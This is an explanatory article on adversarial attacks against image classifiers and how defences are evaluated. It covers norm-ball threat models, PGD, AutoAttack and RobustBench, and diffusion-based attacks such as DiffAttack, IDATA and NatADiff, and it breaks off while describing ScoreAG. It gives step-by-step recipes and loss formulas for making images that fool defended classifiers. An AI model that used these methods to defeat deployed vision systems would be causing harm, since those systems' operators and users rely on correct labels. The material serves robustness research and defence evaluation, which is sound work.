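# Adversarial perturbations generated by diffusion models, and what their transfer shows about defence evaluation

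## What a norm-bounded robustness score claims

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that scores a picture against every label in a fixed list and returns the label with the highest score. In 2013 researchers found that they could change a picture too slightly for a person to notice and still make a network mislabel it, often with high confidence. Such pictures are adversarial examples, meaning inputs built to fool a classifier even though people would still give them their original labels.

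Researchers usually score a defence by how many test images the defended classifier still labels correctly under attack. The attacks are usually allowed to change each pixel by only a small fixed amount. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing random noise step by step, can produce adversarial images without any such limit. Many of these images fool classifiers with good scores, including classifiers the attacker never had access to. Whether that makes the scores wrong depends on what they measure, which is much narrower than "robust" suggests.

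### Threat models and norm balls

A claim of robustness means little without a threat model, which states the changes, knowledge and access that an evaluation allows the attacker. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues), the paper behind the field's main leaderboard, represents the allowed changes as a set Δ. Take a picture x with correct label y, and a classifier f that returns one score per class. An attack succeeds on x if it finds a change δ in Δ such that f's highest-scoring class for x + δ is no longer y.

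Attackers fall into two main groups by their knowledge of the model and access to it. A white-box attacker has the whole model, including its weights, and can compute how a tiny change to each pixel would change the output. A black-box attacker doesn't have the weights, but can send the model images and observe its outputs, or use another classifier (the surrogate model) to build an adversarial image that may also fool the target (the victim model). If the image fools the victim without any queries to it, the attack has transferred.

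Researchers mostly take Δ to be a ball around the original picture. With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, the change δ can be treated as a list of numbers. Its L∞ norm is the largest absolute value in the list, and its L2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squares. The L∞ ball of radius ε contains every picture in which no value differs from the original by more than ε, and the L2 ball of the same radius contains every picture within Euclidean distance ε of the original.

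These shapes are odd, as the standard limit for the photograph dataset ImageNet shows. A colour picture of the usual ImageNet size, 224 × 224 pixels, has three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 in all. The limit is ε = 4/255 in the L∞ norm, which means that every value may move at once by up to four of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. If they all move the full four steps, the L2 length of the change is √150,528 × 4/255, or about 6.1, the largest the ball allows. Brightening the whole picture by 10/255 exceeds the limit two and a half times over, though a person would hardly notice the change. Changing a single value by 5/255 also leaves the ball, although the L2 length of that change is only 0.02.

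On CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny pictures in ten classes, neither the usual L∞ ball nor the usual L2 ball contains the other. Each picture has 3,072 values, so the usual L∞ limit of 8/255 allows an L2 change of up to about 1.7, which is more than the usual L2 limit of 0.5. But the L2 limit lets an attacker change a single value by half its range, which the L∞ limit rules out. A robustness score under one norm therefore can't be read as a score under the other.

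Evaluations use a norm ball mostly because the true label should be the same for every picture inside it. Croce and colleagues take their thresholds from the literature, which set them with this aim. If the ball is small enough, any change of prediction inside it is a mistake. As Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, this lets a computer search for errors without knowing how people would label each altered picture. An evaluation without a norm ball can't rely on this method.

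### Adversarial training and projected gradient descent

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights θ to make its average loss small, where the loss ℓ measures how badly the network does on a labelled picture. Adversarial training makes the average *worst-case* loss small instead. By the account of Talluri (2026), in *Auto-ART*, a review of robustness testing, Madry and colleagues gave it its standard form as a min-max problem:

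min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ℓ( f(x + δ; θ), y ) ]

E is the average over pictures and their labels. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the permitted change that raises the loss most. The outer minimum adjusts the weights to keep that loss small. In practice, the trainer attacks each batch of pictures using the current weights, then updates the weights on the attacked pictures with their correct labels.

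Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a network of useful size, so trainers and evaluators approximate it, most often with projected gradient descent (PGD). For an L∞ ball, PGD runs as follows.

1. Start from a random point in the ball around x. The random start helps where the loss surface is flat or misleading close to the original picture.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture. For each pixel value this tells whether raising it or lowering it would make the classifier do worse.
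3. Keep only the sign of each entry, and move every value by a fixed step α in that direction.
4. Clip any value that has left the ball back to the nearest permitted value, and keep it between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat from step 2 a set number of times, then check whether the classifier now gives a wrong label.

Steps 2 to 4 fit on one line:

xₜ₊₁ = clip( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(f(xₜ), y)) )

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, 2020) uses this update with α = 0.15 · ε in most experiments, and with 20 iterations when the attacker has the model. With ε = 8/255, each step is 1.2 brightness levels, and a pixel that starts at 100 must stay between 92 and 108. Suppose the random start moves it to 103 and its gradient stays positive. Four steps raise it to 107.8, and a fifth would take it to 109, so the clip holds it at 108. If changes in the other pixels then flip the gradient's sign, the next step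 lowers it to 106.8. Twenty steps can cover 24 levels, one and a half times the 16-level range.

Instead of the usual cross-entropy loss, Uesato and colleagues use a margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes. The attacker tries to lower this margin, which is negative exactly when the classifier errs. Uesato and colleagues prefer it because a network's raw scores respond more evenly to small changes than its output probabilities do, which makes the search easier.

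Adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared the adversarially trained models on RobustBench with normally trained networks of the same or a closely related architecture. On average, the adversarially trained models were less accurate on unattacked images, by 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points on ImageNet.

### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

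Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that the classifier labels correctly under *every* change the threat model allows. Checking every change is infeasible; for norm balls, the exact computation is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. So evaluators run an attack and count the pictures that the classifier still labels correctly.

If an attack finds a change that fools the classifier, the classifier is not robust on that picture. If the attack finds nothing, such a change may still exist, because the search may have missed it. So if an attack breaks 40 pictures out of 100, counting those the classifier got wrong from the start, true robust accuracy is at most 60% and could be far lower.

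A small demonstration in the benchmark's documentation, which Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench* page reproduces, shows the bound tightening. It tests an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network on 50 pictures, 46 of which the network labels correctly before any attack. Plain PGD leaves 29 correct, a version of PGD that tunes its own step size leaves 27, and the same method with a different loss breaks one more. The same network's "robust accuracy" therefore falls from 58% to 54% to 52%. Fifty pictures are far too few for a real score (on the leaderboard this model stands at 59.53%), but in general, adding an attack can lower the figure and never raise it.

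Certified methods prove that no permitted change can fool the classifier on a given picture, which gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. This is occasionally close to the upper bound measured with attacks. RobustBench lists a small five-layer network with a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% and a measured one of 32.64%, so the true value lies within a 0.4-point range. But that network labels only 44.73% of unattacked pictures correctly, and the best-scoring models on the leaderboard have no such certificate.

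### AutoAttack and the RobustBench ranking

If a weak attack flatters a defence, then researchers who choose the attack for their own defence have a problem even when they act in good faith. A poor step size or too few iterations will do it. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, takes the choice away. It runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the pictures that have survived so far:

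- self-tuning PGD with the cross-entropy loss;
- self-tuning PGD with a margin loss that stays the same if someone rescales the network's scores;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces an error;
- Square Attack, a black-box method that uses no gradients at all.

Talluri reports that when Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published defences, robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported in all but one case, often by more than 10 points. AutoAttack remains the usual test, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026), a paper on a new kind of defence, describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench.

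RobustBench ranks models by robust accuracy at a fixed radius, which for the L∞ norm is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The ranking uses the lowest accuracy that AutoAttack or any other known attack has produced within that radius. Croce and colleagues exclude classifiers that have generally zero gradients, use randomness when they label a picture, or run an optimisation loop while doing so, because such designs tend to make attacks harder to run without making errors rarer. The rule on randomness excludes most purification defences, which clean a picture with a random process before classifying it.

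In July 2026 Bunzel counted 98 defended models on the CIFAR-10 L∞ list and 30 on the ImageNet one. The CIFAR-10 leader comes from Bartoldson and colleagues, who trained a very wide network with 300 million additional synthetic images; *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked it first in June. MeanSparse is just behind it, and is an operator that its developers add to a network after training, in this case Bartoldson's. The top three ImageNet models all use Swin-L, a large vision transformer, and the first of them, MIMIR, adds training based on reconstructing hidden parts of the image. The ImageNet rows below come from the documentation, which Ecosyste.ms dates to March 2025 at the latest.

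| Dataset and L∞ radius | Model | Accuracy without attack | Best known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues, WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MeanSparse on the same network | 93.60% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Undefended WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | MIMIR, Swin-L | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Adversarially trained Swin-L | 78.92% | 59.56% |
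| ImageNet, 4/255 | MeanSparse, Swin-L | 78.80% | 58.92% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Undefended ResNet-50 | 76.52% | 0.00% |

The ImageNet list omits at least one stronger result, from a very large transformer trained on a billion-picture dataset. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reported that this model's L∞ robust accuracy was 11.4 points above the previous record. Defences have still improved. On CIFAR-10, the 2018 network by Madry and colleagues scores 44.04%, almost 30 points below the current leader's 73.71%, and undefended networks fall to zero. The leader's score means that for about 74 in 100 test pictures, no reported attack causes an error by changing each value by at most eight brightness steps. It does not measure accuracy under larger changes.

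### Two ways to look robust

A defence with a high score can still fail badly in use, for two reasons. The attack used in the evaluation may have been too weak to find fooling images that exist within the stated threat model. Or the attack may have been strong and the score correct, but the threat model too narrow to include the images that fool the defence.

Around 2017 and 2018, several defences scored well because they spoiled the gradients that attacks depend on, for instance by rounding pixel values or adding random steps. Researchers call this gradient masking, or obfuscated gradients. An attack like PGD then fails to find errors that are still there. Talluri credits Athalye and colleagues with breaking seven defences with this flaw, all from a single 2018 conference. Uesato and colleagues reached the same conclusion with an attack that doesn't use exact gradients. It nudges the picture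 in random directions and uses the classifier's scores to estimate which way to go. Under this attack, PixelDefend, which used a generative model to clean CIFAR-10 pictures, fell from 75% to under 10%, and a denoising defence on ImageNet fell from 75% to 0%. The attack stayed inside the norm ball, so the earlier figures had been wrong. Adversarial training, at 47% in the same comparison, lost little.

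Transfer attacks can mislead in the same way. Uesato and colleagues describe a classifier that lost almost no accuracy against adversarial images crafted on a surrogate model, although its true accuracy under attack was 0%. The surrogate and the classifier had different weak points, so a failed transfer is poor evidence of a good defence.

AutoAttack has made this kind of error rarer but has not eliminated it. MeanSparse scored 75.28% on AutoAttack, above the 73.71% of the network it builds on. An attack that replaced the added operator with a smoother approximation when computing gradients lowered the score to 73.10%, below that network's. (Bunzel, who uses the AutoAttack column, still names MeanSparse as the most robust model.) A defence that adds a differential-equation layer to an existing network scored 71.28% on AutoAttack, but 64.20% once RobustBench counted images transferred from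 the underlying network, which itself scores 66.56%. When transferred images fool a model more often than a white-box attack does, the white-box attack is usually flawed. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) object more generally in *Adversarial Frontiers* that AutoAttack doesn't show how close it has come to the worst case, so a high score could reflect a weak attack rather than a strong defence.

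Searching harder for attacks inside the norm ball cannot show that the threat model is too narrow. In an example from the benchmark's documentation, an undefended network correctly classified 74.4% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images under heavy artificial fog, while three adversarially trained networks scored 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. Fog is a large, smooth change outside the L∞ ball, and it was applied without any attempt to fool the networks. It is an unfavourable case for adversarial training, which helps on average across the corruptions in that test set. The three networks' norm-bounded scores were valid, but they did not reveal the weakness to fog.

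Deliberate attacks of mixed kinds do more damage. In a 2023 benchmark summarised by Talluri, which tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths each, accuracy under the worst attack fell below random guessing. Scionis and colleagues found that keeping the L∞ norm but moving away from the usual radius ε shifted all ten of their ImageNet models by at least two places in the ranking. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small norm-bounded changes "a necessary but not sufficient notion of robustness". Researchers disagree about how far a defence should be judged on attacks outside its norm ball.

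The two failures can often be told apart by subtracting the original image from the adversarial one and taking the norm of the difference. If the norm is at most ε, the adversarial image falls inside the stated threat model, and the published robust accuracy must be lowered if the evaluation had counted the original as correctly classified under attack. A score of 73.71% already counts about 26 images in 100 as errors, so finding another adversarial image for one of those doesn't change the score. If the norm is larger than ε, the published figure stands, and the image is evidence about a different threat model, provided that people still see the original object in it. This test doesn't work when a diffusion model generates an adversarial image from only noise and a class label, because there is no original to compare it with.

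## How diffusion models are steered to make adversarial images

Some diffusion attacks modify an existing photograph, while others generate a new image from noise. In both cases, the attacker can intervene at any denoising step. PGD can only change pixels, but a diffusion attack can alter a partly denoised image and let the model finish it, so the change tends to look more like part of the scene and less like static.

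### From noise to a picture

Training a diffusion model starts with ruining pictures, which is the easy direction. Take a picture x₀ and random Gaussian noise n of the same size. The noisy picture at level t is

xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · n

Here aₜ falls from nearly 1 at the lowest noise level to nearly 0 at the highest, usually the thousandth. A neural network receives xₜ and t and predicts the noise n. Training minimises the squared difference between the predicted and true noise, averaged over many pictures and all noise levels.

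With n̂(xₜ) for the prediction, rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the clean picture:

x̂₀ = ( xₜ − √(1 − aₜ) · n̂(xₜ) ) / √aₜ

Suppose aₜ = 0.64, so √aₜ = 0.8 and √(1 − aₜ) = 0.6. A pixel value of 1 with noise of 0.5 becomes 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1. If the network predicts noise of 0.4 instead of 0.5, the estimated pixel value is (1.1 − 0.24) / 0.8 = 1.075, which is slightly too bright.

A single jump to this estimate gives a poorer picture than many small steps do. DDIM, the sampler behind most of the attacks below, therefore combines the estimate with a little less noise than before, and then asks the network for a new prediction:

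xₜ₋₁ = √aₜ₋₁ · x̂₀ + √(1 − aₜ₋₁) · n̂(xₜ)

The sampler adds no new randomness, so the same starting noise always gives the same picture. In practice it skips most of the thousand noise levels and takes perhaps 20 to 200 steps.

An ordinary classifier is unreliable on the half-finished image xₜ because it was not trained on heavily noised images. An attacker can instead run the classifier on the clean estimate, x̂₀, to predict how the finished image will be classified.

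### Latents, inversion and prompts

Stable Diffusion, the open model that most of these attacks use, adds and removes noise in a compressed version of the picture called the latent. An encoder turns the pixels into this smaller grid of numbers, and a decoder turns the result back into pixels. For a picture of 224 × 224 pixels, the latent has 28 × 28 positions with four numbers each, so it represents 150,528 pixel values with 3,136 numbers. Each position covers a patch of 8 × 8 pixels, and changing it can shift an edge or alter a texture across the whole patch.

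To edit a real photograph this way, the attacker needs a noisy latent from which the sampler will recreate that photograph. Adding random noise would give a similar picture but not the same one. DDIM inversion estimates the required latent by running the sampler's deterministic steps backwards, from the clean latent towards noise. Each backward step should use the noise prediction at the next, noisier latent, but that latent hasn't been computed yet, so the step uses the prediction at the current latent instead. The two predictions are close when the steps are small, but the errors add up and the reconstruction drifts from the original.

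Stable Diffusion also takes a text prompt. Classifier-free guidance controls how strongly the prompt c acts, by comparing the network's prediction with and without it:

ñ = n̂(xₜ, ∅) + w · [ n̂(xₜ, c) − n̂(xₜ, ∅) ]

The symbol ∅ stands for an empty prompt. At w = 0 the prompt has no effect, at w = 1 the sampler uses the prompted prediction unchanged, and above 1 it amplifies the difference the prompt makes.

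### Editing the latent of a photograph

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced DiffAttack in *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack*. (Kang and colleagues gave the same name to a different attack, aimed at purification defences.) The attack leaves the network's weights alone and searches for a change to the photograph's noisy latent that lowers a sum of three terms:

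L = 10 · L_attack + 10,000 · L_transfer + 100 · L_structure

L_attack is the negative of the surrogate's cross-entropy loss on the finished picture, so lowering it pushes the surrogate towards an error. The other two terms use attention maps, which are tables of weights inside the denoising network.

Cross-attention maps link positions in the picture to words in the prompt. When the prompt names the object, the weights for that word concentrate on the object, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that the diffusion model can recognise it. L_transfer is the variance of the map, averaged over the denoising steps. The variance is high when all the weight is on the object and zero when the weight is perfectly even, so lowering this term spreads the weight until it is no longer concentrated on the object.

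Self-attention maps link positions in the picture to one another and record its layout. L_structure is the squared difference between the self-attention maps of the edited latent and an untouched copy. The three multipliers balance terms with very different scales, so the cross-attention term's multiplier of 10,000 doesn't make it the most important.

Suppose an attacker uses the published settings on a photograph of a hot-air balloon, with Inception-v3, an older convolutional classifier, as the surrogate.

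1. Encode the photograph into its latent.
2. Run DDIM inversion for five steps of a 20-step schedule, with w = 0. The latent is now partly noise, but it still fixes the position and rough shape of the balloon.
3. Adjust the numbers that represent the empty prompt until denoising reproduces the photograph closely. This corrects for the drift of the inversion.
4. Set one copy of the noisy latent aside. Denoise the other through the five steps with the class name as the prompt and w = 2.5, record the attention maps, and decode the result into a picture.
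5. Give this picture to Inception-v3 and compute the three terms.
6. Trace the gradient of their sum back through the classifier, the decoder and all five denoising steps to the noisy latent, and move the latent slightly in the direction that lowers the sum.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 until the latent has had 30 updates, then decode it and show the picture to the victim models.

The structure term and the depth of the inversion are the only restraints on the final change, since none of the seven steps clips the picture back into a norm ball as PGD does. Depth matters a great deal because denoising settles the layout early and the fine detail late. Chen and colleagues measured naturalness with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of a set of pictures with those of real photographs and is lower when the two are more alike. The unattacked pictures scored 57.8, while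 inverting ten steps gave 97.9 and inverting five gave 66.7. The structure term and the correction in step 3 lowered the score to 62.3.

The attack also takes more time and memory than a standard pixel attack. On the same graphics card, one picture took about 30 seconds and 14 gigabytes of memory, compared with 0.2 seconds and 0.3 gigabytes for the pixel attack. Much of that time and memory goes to step 6, because the program must keep the intermediate results of every denoising step to trace the gradient back through them. A deeper inversion therefore needs more memory, and it also damages the picture more.

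ACA (adversarial content attack), also from 2023, optimises an inverted latent but uses a shortcut called the skipped gradient. It computes how the loss depends on the final latent, then treats the whole denoising chain as multiplication by a constant. This can work because, in the formula for the clean estimate, moving xₜ by one unit moves the estimate by 1/√aₜ units in the same direction (1.25 units in the example above) if the noise prediction stays fixed. The prediction does change with xₜ, so the resulting direction is only approximate.

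ACA also alters the content of a photograph more freely than Chen and colleagues' attack. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IDATA*, compared the two using LPIPS, a learned measure of visual difference that is zero for identical pictures. ACA's images scored about 0.38 and those of DiffAttack (Chen et al.) about 0.14. (Pan and colleagues nonetheless list ACA among the attacks whose memory use grows with the number of denoising steps, which is the cost that a skipped gradient should avoid.)

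Their own attack, IDATA, published in August 2026, keeps the full gradient but no longer stores the intermediate results. It runs two copies of the latent, x and y, side by side. In each denoising step, the program updates one copy with a noise prediction made from the other, and then the reverse:

u = k · x + m · n̂(y)
v = k · y + m · n̂(u)

Here k and m are known numbers from the noise schedule. Someone who has only u and v can recover the earlier pair exactly:

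y = ( v − m · n̂(u) ) / k
x = ( u − m · n̂(y) ) / k

IDATA uses invertible diffusion steps, so the program can rebuild each earlier state when calculating gradients. After every step, it slightly mixes its two copies of the latent, combining 93% of one with 7% of the other, which is also easy to undo. In Pan and colleagues' test, the invertible steps cut peak memory from 37.9 to 13.1 gigabytes, which lets IDATA start from a latent 20 steps deep in a 50-step schedule.

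IDATA also restricts the change to low frequencies, meaning broad variations across the picture rather than fine detail. A Haar wavelet transform replaces each 2 × 2 block of latent values with their average and three numbers for the differences among them. The attack alters only the averages, so the four values in a block always change together. Each block covers about 16 × 16 pixels in the picture. This restriction applies only to the noisy latent, and the 20 denoising steps that follow can still turn a broad change into fine detail. The loss also penalises LPIPS directly.

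### Steering the sampler with a classifier

An attacker who doesn't need to preserve a particular photograph can start from pure noise and steer every step of the sampling. AdvDiff, by Dai and colleagues, works this way, and Collins, French and colleagues (2025) set out its formula in *NatADiff*, a paper on a successor method. The attacker picks a true class y and a wrong class ỹ, and wants a picture that people recognise as y and the classifier labels ỹ. AdvDiff treats this as drawing a picture x with probability proportional to

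p(x) · p(y | x) · p(ỹ | x)

The first factor favours natural pictures, the second pictures of the true class, and the third pictures that the classifier assigns to the wrong class. Multiplying them in this way assumes that the two labels are independent of each other once the picture is given. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the three gradients simply add up, and the result is a corrected noise prediction:

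n_adv = n̂(xₜ, ∅) + w · [ n̂(xₜ, y) − n̂(xₜ, ∅) ] − s · √(1 − aₜ) · ∇ log p(ỹ | xₜ)

Everything before the last term is classifier-free guidance towards the true class. The last term is the classifier's gradient, with strength s. It is negative because the sampler subtracts the predicted noise, so subtracting the gradient from that noise moves the picture towards ỹ. The sampler then takes its usual step with n_adv in place of n̂.

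Adding the classifier term can change the picture very little. Collins and colleagues compared pictures made with and without it, and the difference was so slight that they class it as a norm-bounded perturbation. They hypothesise that the result is a compromise between the diffusion model, which pulls the sample towards natural pictures, and the classifier, which pulls it towards the nearest picture it would label ỹ. For an ordinarily trained classifier, that picture usually differs from a natural one by only an invisible perturbation, so the sampler doesn't need to draw anything new.

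NatADiff is designed to force visible changes to the image. It classifies the clean estimate x̂₀ instead of the noisy image, and averages the classifier's scores over several transformed copies before taking the gradient. Rotating, cropping or shifting an image tends to stop fine pixel patterns from fooling the classifier, so the averaging weakens the gradient towards those patterns but preserves it towards visible features.

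It also adds what Collins and colleagues call adversarial boundary guidance. In one of their examples the true class is "tiger" and the wrong class is "toilet paper". The attack uses two prompts, "tiger" and "toilet paper and tiger". Let v_true be the difference that the first prompt makes to the noise prediction, compared with an empty prompt, and v_mix the difference that the second makes. The corrected prediction is then

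n_nat = n̂(xₜ, ∅) + (1 − μ) · w · v_true + μ · ρ · v_mix − s · √(1 − aₜ) · g

where g is the averaged classifier gradient, scaled to length one, and ρ sets the strength of the mixed prompt. The number μ, between 0 and 1, controls the mixture. At μ = 0 the mixed prompt drops out and leaves AdvDiff's form of guidance. At μ = 0.2, the value in the main experiments, a fifth of the prompt guidance goes towards pictures that combine the two classes.

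Larger values of μ can change what the picture shows. Some samples contained objects from both the true class and the wrong one, and in others the wrong class had completely replaced the true one. If the picture now shows toilet paper, a classifier that labels it "toilet paper" is correct. Collins and colleagues chose 0.2 after inspecting samples by eye and finding neither problem at that value.

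Steering this hard can ruin the picture, so for part of the schedule NatADiff adds some noise back and repeats the denoising, which may repair the damage. If the finished picture doesn't fool the surrogate, the program raises μ above its initial value of 0.2, raises s, and tries again. One picture takes about 103 seconds.

The wrong class is either picked at random or is the one whose name is closest in meaning to the true class, as measured by the text encoder of CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions. Using the closest class makes the attack easier but can make the error trivial, such as confusing two similar dog breeds.

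A diffusion attack can work without a classifier's gradient. In *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) edit a photograph's latent during the last five denoising steps by trying small changes and checking the victim model's output probabilities. This takes hundreds of queries to the victim model per picture, so a successful attack does not count as transfer.

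### Diffusion inside a norm ball

Diff-PGD adds a diffusion model to the PGD loop. In each iteration it adds noise to the current picture, denoises it, gives the result to the classifier, and backpropagates through all of these steps. It then takes the usual signed step and clips the picture back into the L∞ ball. This favours changes that still work after denoising. The clipped picture obeys the norm bound, but it may break the bound if the attacker runs it through the diffusion model again before saving it. An evaluator therefore has to check the file that the victim receives.

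"Diffusion-generated" therefore describes how somebody made an image, and "unrestricted" describes what an evaluation allows. Neither implies the other, and all four combinations exist:

| Attack | Uses a diffusion model | Limits the change in pixel norm |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | No | Yes |
| Natural Color Fool, which shifts a photograph's colours | No | No |
| Diff-PGD | Yes | Yes |
| DiffAttack (Chen et al.) | Yes | No |

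The literature often blurs the two terms. Chen, Cheng and colleagues, for example, mention Diff-PGD in a passage on unrestricted examples. Their own attack limits each change to the latent to 0.1 in the L∞ norm, but this doesn't limit the change in the pixels, because the decoder and the remaining denoising steps can enlarge it. IDATA's depth was chosen to keep LPIPS within 0.14. Both limits are budgets, but neither is the one used in a pixel-norm robustness score.

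An unrestricted attack can also produce a small change. For example, Collins and colleagues found near-invisible differences with AdvDiff's guidance. But these were differences from other generated images, not from photographs in the test set, so a successful attack does not change the published robust accuracy.

### Why these images might transfer

There is no obvious reason for an attack on one classifier to work on another. The papers propose several reasons why diffusion-generated images should transfer in this way, and test some of them with ablations, which remove one component of a method and measure what changes. The figures below are error rates, the share of attacked images that the victim classifiers mislabel, including those they would have mislabelled without the attack. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, eleven ordinarily trained classifiers had an average error rate of 10.6%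 on the 1,000 original photographs.

The most distinctive proposal is to use the diffusion model as a second surrogate. Pretrained diffusion models can be used to build working classifiers, so an image that disrupts the model's recognition of the object might disrupt other classifiers as well. L_transfer is meant to cause this disruption, but the ablation gives little support for it. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the attack without a prompt or L_transfer produced an average error of 30.0% on the other ten classifiers. Prompt guidance raised this to 33.5%, and adding L_transfer raised it to 34.6%.

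Adding a real second classifier could help far more than L_transfer, but the benefit depended on the classifier. When Chen and colleagues dropped L_transfer and attacked VGG-19 and ResNet-50 together, instead of VGG-19 alone, the error on the remaining nine models rose from 59.9% to 72.9%. Using CLIP as the second surrogate in place of L_transfer raised the error on the ten models other than VGG-19 only from 61.8% to 62.7%. The diffusion model may well recognise objects, but flattening its attention maps with L_transfer adds only about one point of transfer.

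Another proposed explanation for transfer is that pixel attacks produce fine noise that fits the surrogate closely, while denoising removes this noise and leaves changes to shapes and textures, which other classifiers also rely on. To test how much the diffusion model contributed, Chen and colleagues removed it and attacked the pixels directly for the same number of iterations. The error fell from 33.5% to 25.5% on ordinary classifiers, and from 53.1% to 32.0% on four defended ones.

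These are large differences, but the comparison is uneven. The pixel attack could change each value by at most 16 of the 255 brightness steps, while the latent attack had no such limit. Because the attacks differed in both the size and the kind of change, the experiment doesn't show that the latent attack's changes transfer because they are semantic. The pixel attack's images also had a worse FID (69.2 against 61.6), so the diffusion model seems to offer a better trade-off between naturalness and transfer.

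Other trials in the same paper suggest that the amount of change matters a good deal, since the variants of this method that disturbed the pictures more also transferred better. Altering the prompt's numerical representation instead of the latent, arguably the most semantic edit of all, fooled Inception-v3 about as often, but the error on other models was only 19.9%, against 34.6% for the latent edit. Its FID was 58.8, hardly above that of the original photographs. Editing only the object gave errors between 23.5% and 26.7%, also with a low FID. In a test on VGG-19, removing the constraints on structure raised the error from 61.8% to 74.5% and the FID from 63.9 to 96.2.

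The claim about low frequencies is narrower and easier to test. Pan and colleagues argue that broad structure means the same to every classifier while fine detail is peculiar to each, and their abstract says that the low-frequency limit improves transfer. Their ablation points the other way:

| Invertible steps | Low-frequency limit | Average error on victims | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 67.1% | 0.162 |
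| No | Yes | 64.4% | 0.143 |
| Yes | No | 67.3% | 0.159 |
| Yes | Yes | 65.0% | 0.138 |

The limit made the changes less visible but reduced transfer by two to three points. It might still give better transfer at equal visibility if an attacker made a larger change to bring LPIPS up to the same level, but this table doesn't include that comparison. The invertible steps left transfer almost unchanged at a fixed depth, so their benefit is lower memory use.

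NatADiff is based on the idea that different classifiers rely on the same misleading cues. If most photographs of sharks show the sea, separately trained classifiers may all learn to associate the sea with sharks and then fail to recognise a shark lying on sand. Collins and colleagues illustrate this with real photographs that a ResNet-50 mislabels. In one, the classifier's gradient for "snowplow" concentrates on a school bus and the snowbanks beside it. If several models rely on the same cue, adding it to a picture should mislead them all.

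The ablations are consistent with this account but do not establish it. With a ResNet-50 surrogate, raising μ from 0 to 0.2 increased the average error on the eight other classifiers from 46.7% to 51.8%, and raising it to 0.5 increased the error to 65.9%. But at the higher settings the wrong object sometimes appears in full, so part of the increase may come from classifiers correctly labelling that object. At the default setting, averaging over transformed copies increased the error more than boundary guidance did. Removing the averaging reduced the error from 51.8% to 42.4%, but also improved the FID from 66.5 to 56.7. None of these experiments tested whether two classifiers failed on the same picture because of the same cue, so that part of the explanation remains conjecture.

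Results from the two other papers suggest that steering towards a rival class isn't enough by itself. When Chen and colleagues directed their attack towards the classes that the surrogate ranked next, the surrogate failed more often, but the error on other models fell from 34.6% to about 30%. Chen, Cheng and colleagues added guidance during denoising towards the class the victim model ranked second. Without their latent search, ResNet-50 still labelled 85.2% of the images correctly. The search without this guidance cut accuracy to 20.8%, and combining the two cut it to 14.2%. This attack queries its victim, so the results can't establish why images transfer, but the guidance helped mainly as an addition to a search that already worked.

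## Direct diffusion attacks on adversarially trained classifiers

One way to test whether a threat model is too narrow is to drop its norm bound and give the attacker white-box access to the defended classifier. The attack then needs no surrogate, so a failure can't be due to a badly matched one. In published tests of this kind, diffusion attacks remove much of the accuracy that adversarially trained classifiers keep inside the norm ball. Some attacks that use no diffusion model remove about as much, so the weakness isn't specific to diffusion.

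### Accuracy under AdvDiffuser and ScoreAG

*AdvDiffuser* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023) puts a small PGD attack inside every denoising step. After the sampler removes some noise, PGD pushes the partly denoised image towards misclassification, within an L2 ball whose radius shrinks with the remaining noise. To protect the main object, the method uses Grad-CAM to map the regions a classifier relies on, then restores the original photograph there with a matching amount of noise, so most of the change ends up in the background. Each step obeys a norm limit, but the finished image doesn't, because up to 400 small changes can add up.

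On 1,000 ImageNet images, this attack reduced the accuracy of three adversarially trained networks to between 0.2% and 0.6%. Their published robust accuracies at ε = 4/255 were 29.2% to 38.1%. Two of the three were the strongest convolutional networks on RobustBench at the time, but the current ImageNet leader scores over 20 points higher.

Chen, Gao and colleagues summarise their results as success rates near 100%, which overstates the CIFAR-10 results. They label the CIFAR-10 figures as attack success, but the figure for an undefended network is 0.27%, which makes sense only as the accuracy left after the attack. If so, three networks trained against L2 attacks still fell sharply, from published robust accuracies of 80–82% to about 10–12%.

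ScoreAG, which Kollovieh, Gosch and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Robustness via Score-Based Adversarial Image Generation*, introduced, starts from pure noise and steers the whole denoising process back towards a chosen photograph x*. At each step it follows the sum of three gradients:

∇ log p(xₜ | y) + s_x · ∇ log p(x* | xₜ) + s_y · ∇ log p(ỹ | x̂₀)

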